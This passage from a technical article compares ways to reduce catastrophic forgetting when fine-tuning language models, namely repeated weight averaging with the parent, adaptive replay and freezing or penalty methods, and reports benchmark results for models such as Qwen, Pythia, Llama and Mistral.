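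new θ = (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλ · θ_parent − η · gradient

A normal step followed by averaging has the same form, with β in place of ηλ and a slightly smaller gradient term. A learning rate of 0.01 and a λ of 10 therefore correspond to a β of 0.1. Kleiman and colleagues averaged only a few times, so the parent copy could stay out of memory for most of training.

The language models were trained on mathematics and then on law. The law column shows results on CaseHOLD, one of three legal tests, and all figures are percentages.

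| Training on law | Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B, law | Pythia-2.8B, mathematics | Pythia-2.8B, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60 | 26 | 38 | 19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 78 | 0 | 76 |
| One average at the end | 1 | 81 | 5 | 74 |
| Four averages during training | 35 | 79 | 31 | 67 |
| Replay, with 10% mathematics | 51 | 79 | 33 | 72 |
| Both subjects together from the start | 59 | 83 | 40 | 76 |

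Averaging once at the end preserved almost none of the mathematical skill, but averaging four times preserved more than half of it. Averaging four times did not lower Qwen's score on the law test, but it lowered Pythia's by nine points. In a third model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, averaging four times preserved all the mathematical skill, but accuracy on a test about terms of service stayed at its original 13%, as it did with replay. Ordinary training had raised that accuracy to 86%.

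Averaging is a crude method because it works by keeping the model close to its parent, while replay can let the model move a long way in directions that do little harm. After ordinary law training, the Pythia model was 91 units from its mathematics-trained parent and had forgotten its mathematics. With four averages it moved 24 units and scored 31%. With replay it moved 82 units and scored 33%.

On a small network that learned to read even digits and then odd ones, averaging balanced the two tasks better than either EWC or a penalty applied equally to every weight, and EWC did worst. Li and colleagues had also found little benefit from weighting their penalty by importance.

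### Modern replay

For replay, which psychologists called rehearsal, Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, write the loss as

total loss = average loss on new examples + λ · average loss on stored old examples

No parameter has to stay fixed. Whenever training on the child task starts to worsen the network's answers to the old examples, those examples produce a gradient, so the network can use any combination of weights that suits both tasks.

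Lu and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA on a series of tasks and compared schedules for replaying old examples. Their method estimates how well the model remembers each old example and lowers that estimate over time, faster for examples with a high loss. It replays the examples with the lowest estimates most often, and the gaps between replay sessions grow as training continues. At the simplest setting, an example with an estimate of 0.4 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with an estimate of 0.8.

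In a series of three tasks, Mistral-7B averaged 48.5% on general knowledge, school mathematics and competition mathematics without replay, 49.2% with replay at fixed intervals and 50.8% with adaptive replay. Llama and Qwen models also gained about two points from adaptive replay. These gains are small, but there was little forgetting to prevent after only three tasks. In a series of eleven tasks, replay at fixed intervals raised one model's score on school mathematics from 52.0% to 63.8% but lowered its scores on two other tasks by about a point.

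The main drawback of replay is that it needs old data. Kleiman and colleagues point out that the storage and computation needed for training grow with the number of tasks, and that keeping old examples can threaten privacy. Companies that release open models often don't publish their pretraining data, so users who fine-tune those models have to find substitutes.

### The costs side by side

Han and colleagues compared several methods on the same task, training Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean. None of the methods needs old data. The middle columns show how much forgetting each method prevented and how much it changed the improvement on Korean, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

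| Method | Forgetting prevented (%) | Change in learning (%) | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ε for the output layer | 69.5 | +0.4 | None |
| Freezing output vectors of rare word pieces | 70.7 | −1.4 | Almost none |
| Freezing the six layers nearest the input | −2.5 | −11.4 | None |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 12.0 | −27.1 | Less than full fine-tuning |
| Weak penalty on distance from the parent | 11.2 | −1.3 | Copy of the parent |
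| Strong penalty on distance from the parent | 64.3 | −15.4 | Copy of the parent |
| Very low learning rate | 98.8 | −53.8 | None |
| Penalty on changed predictions | 96.5 | −95.3 | Copy of the parent |

The last method penalized the model for changing its predictions on the Korean text itself, so it prevented nearly all learning. Marek and colleagues had applied a similar penalty to text that the parent generated, which avoids this problem.

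Methods that protect the output layer have an advantage in this ranking because missing vocabulary causes much of the damage in Korean training. The ranking would probably differ for English instructions. The comparison also leaves out repeated averaging during training and EWC, which needs parent data to estimate its importance values.

Replay and freezing can prevent more forgetting together than either does alone. On the same Korean task, replaying old text as 1% of the training data prevented 28% of the forgetting, the higher ε prevented 70%, and the two together prevented 80%. For OLMo-2-1B, replay alone prevented 38%, the higher ε alone 43%, and both together 74%.
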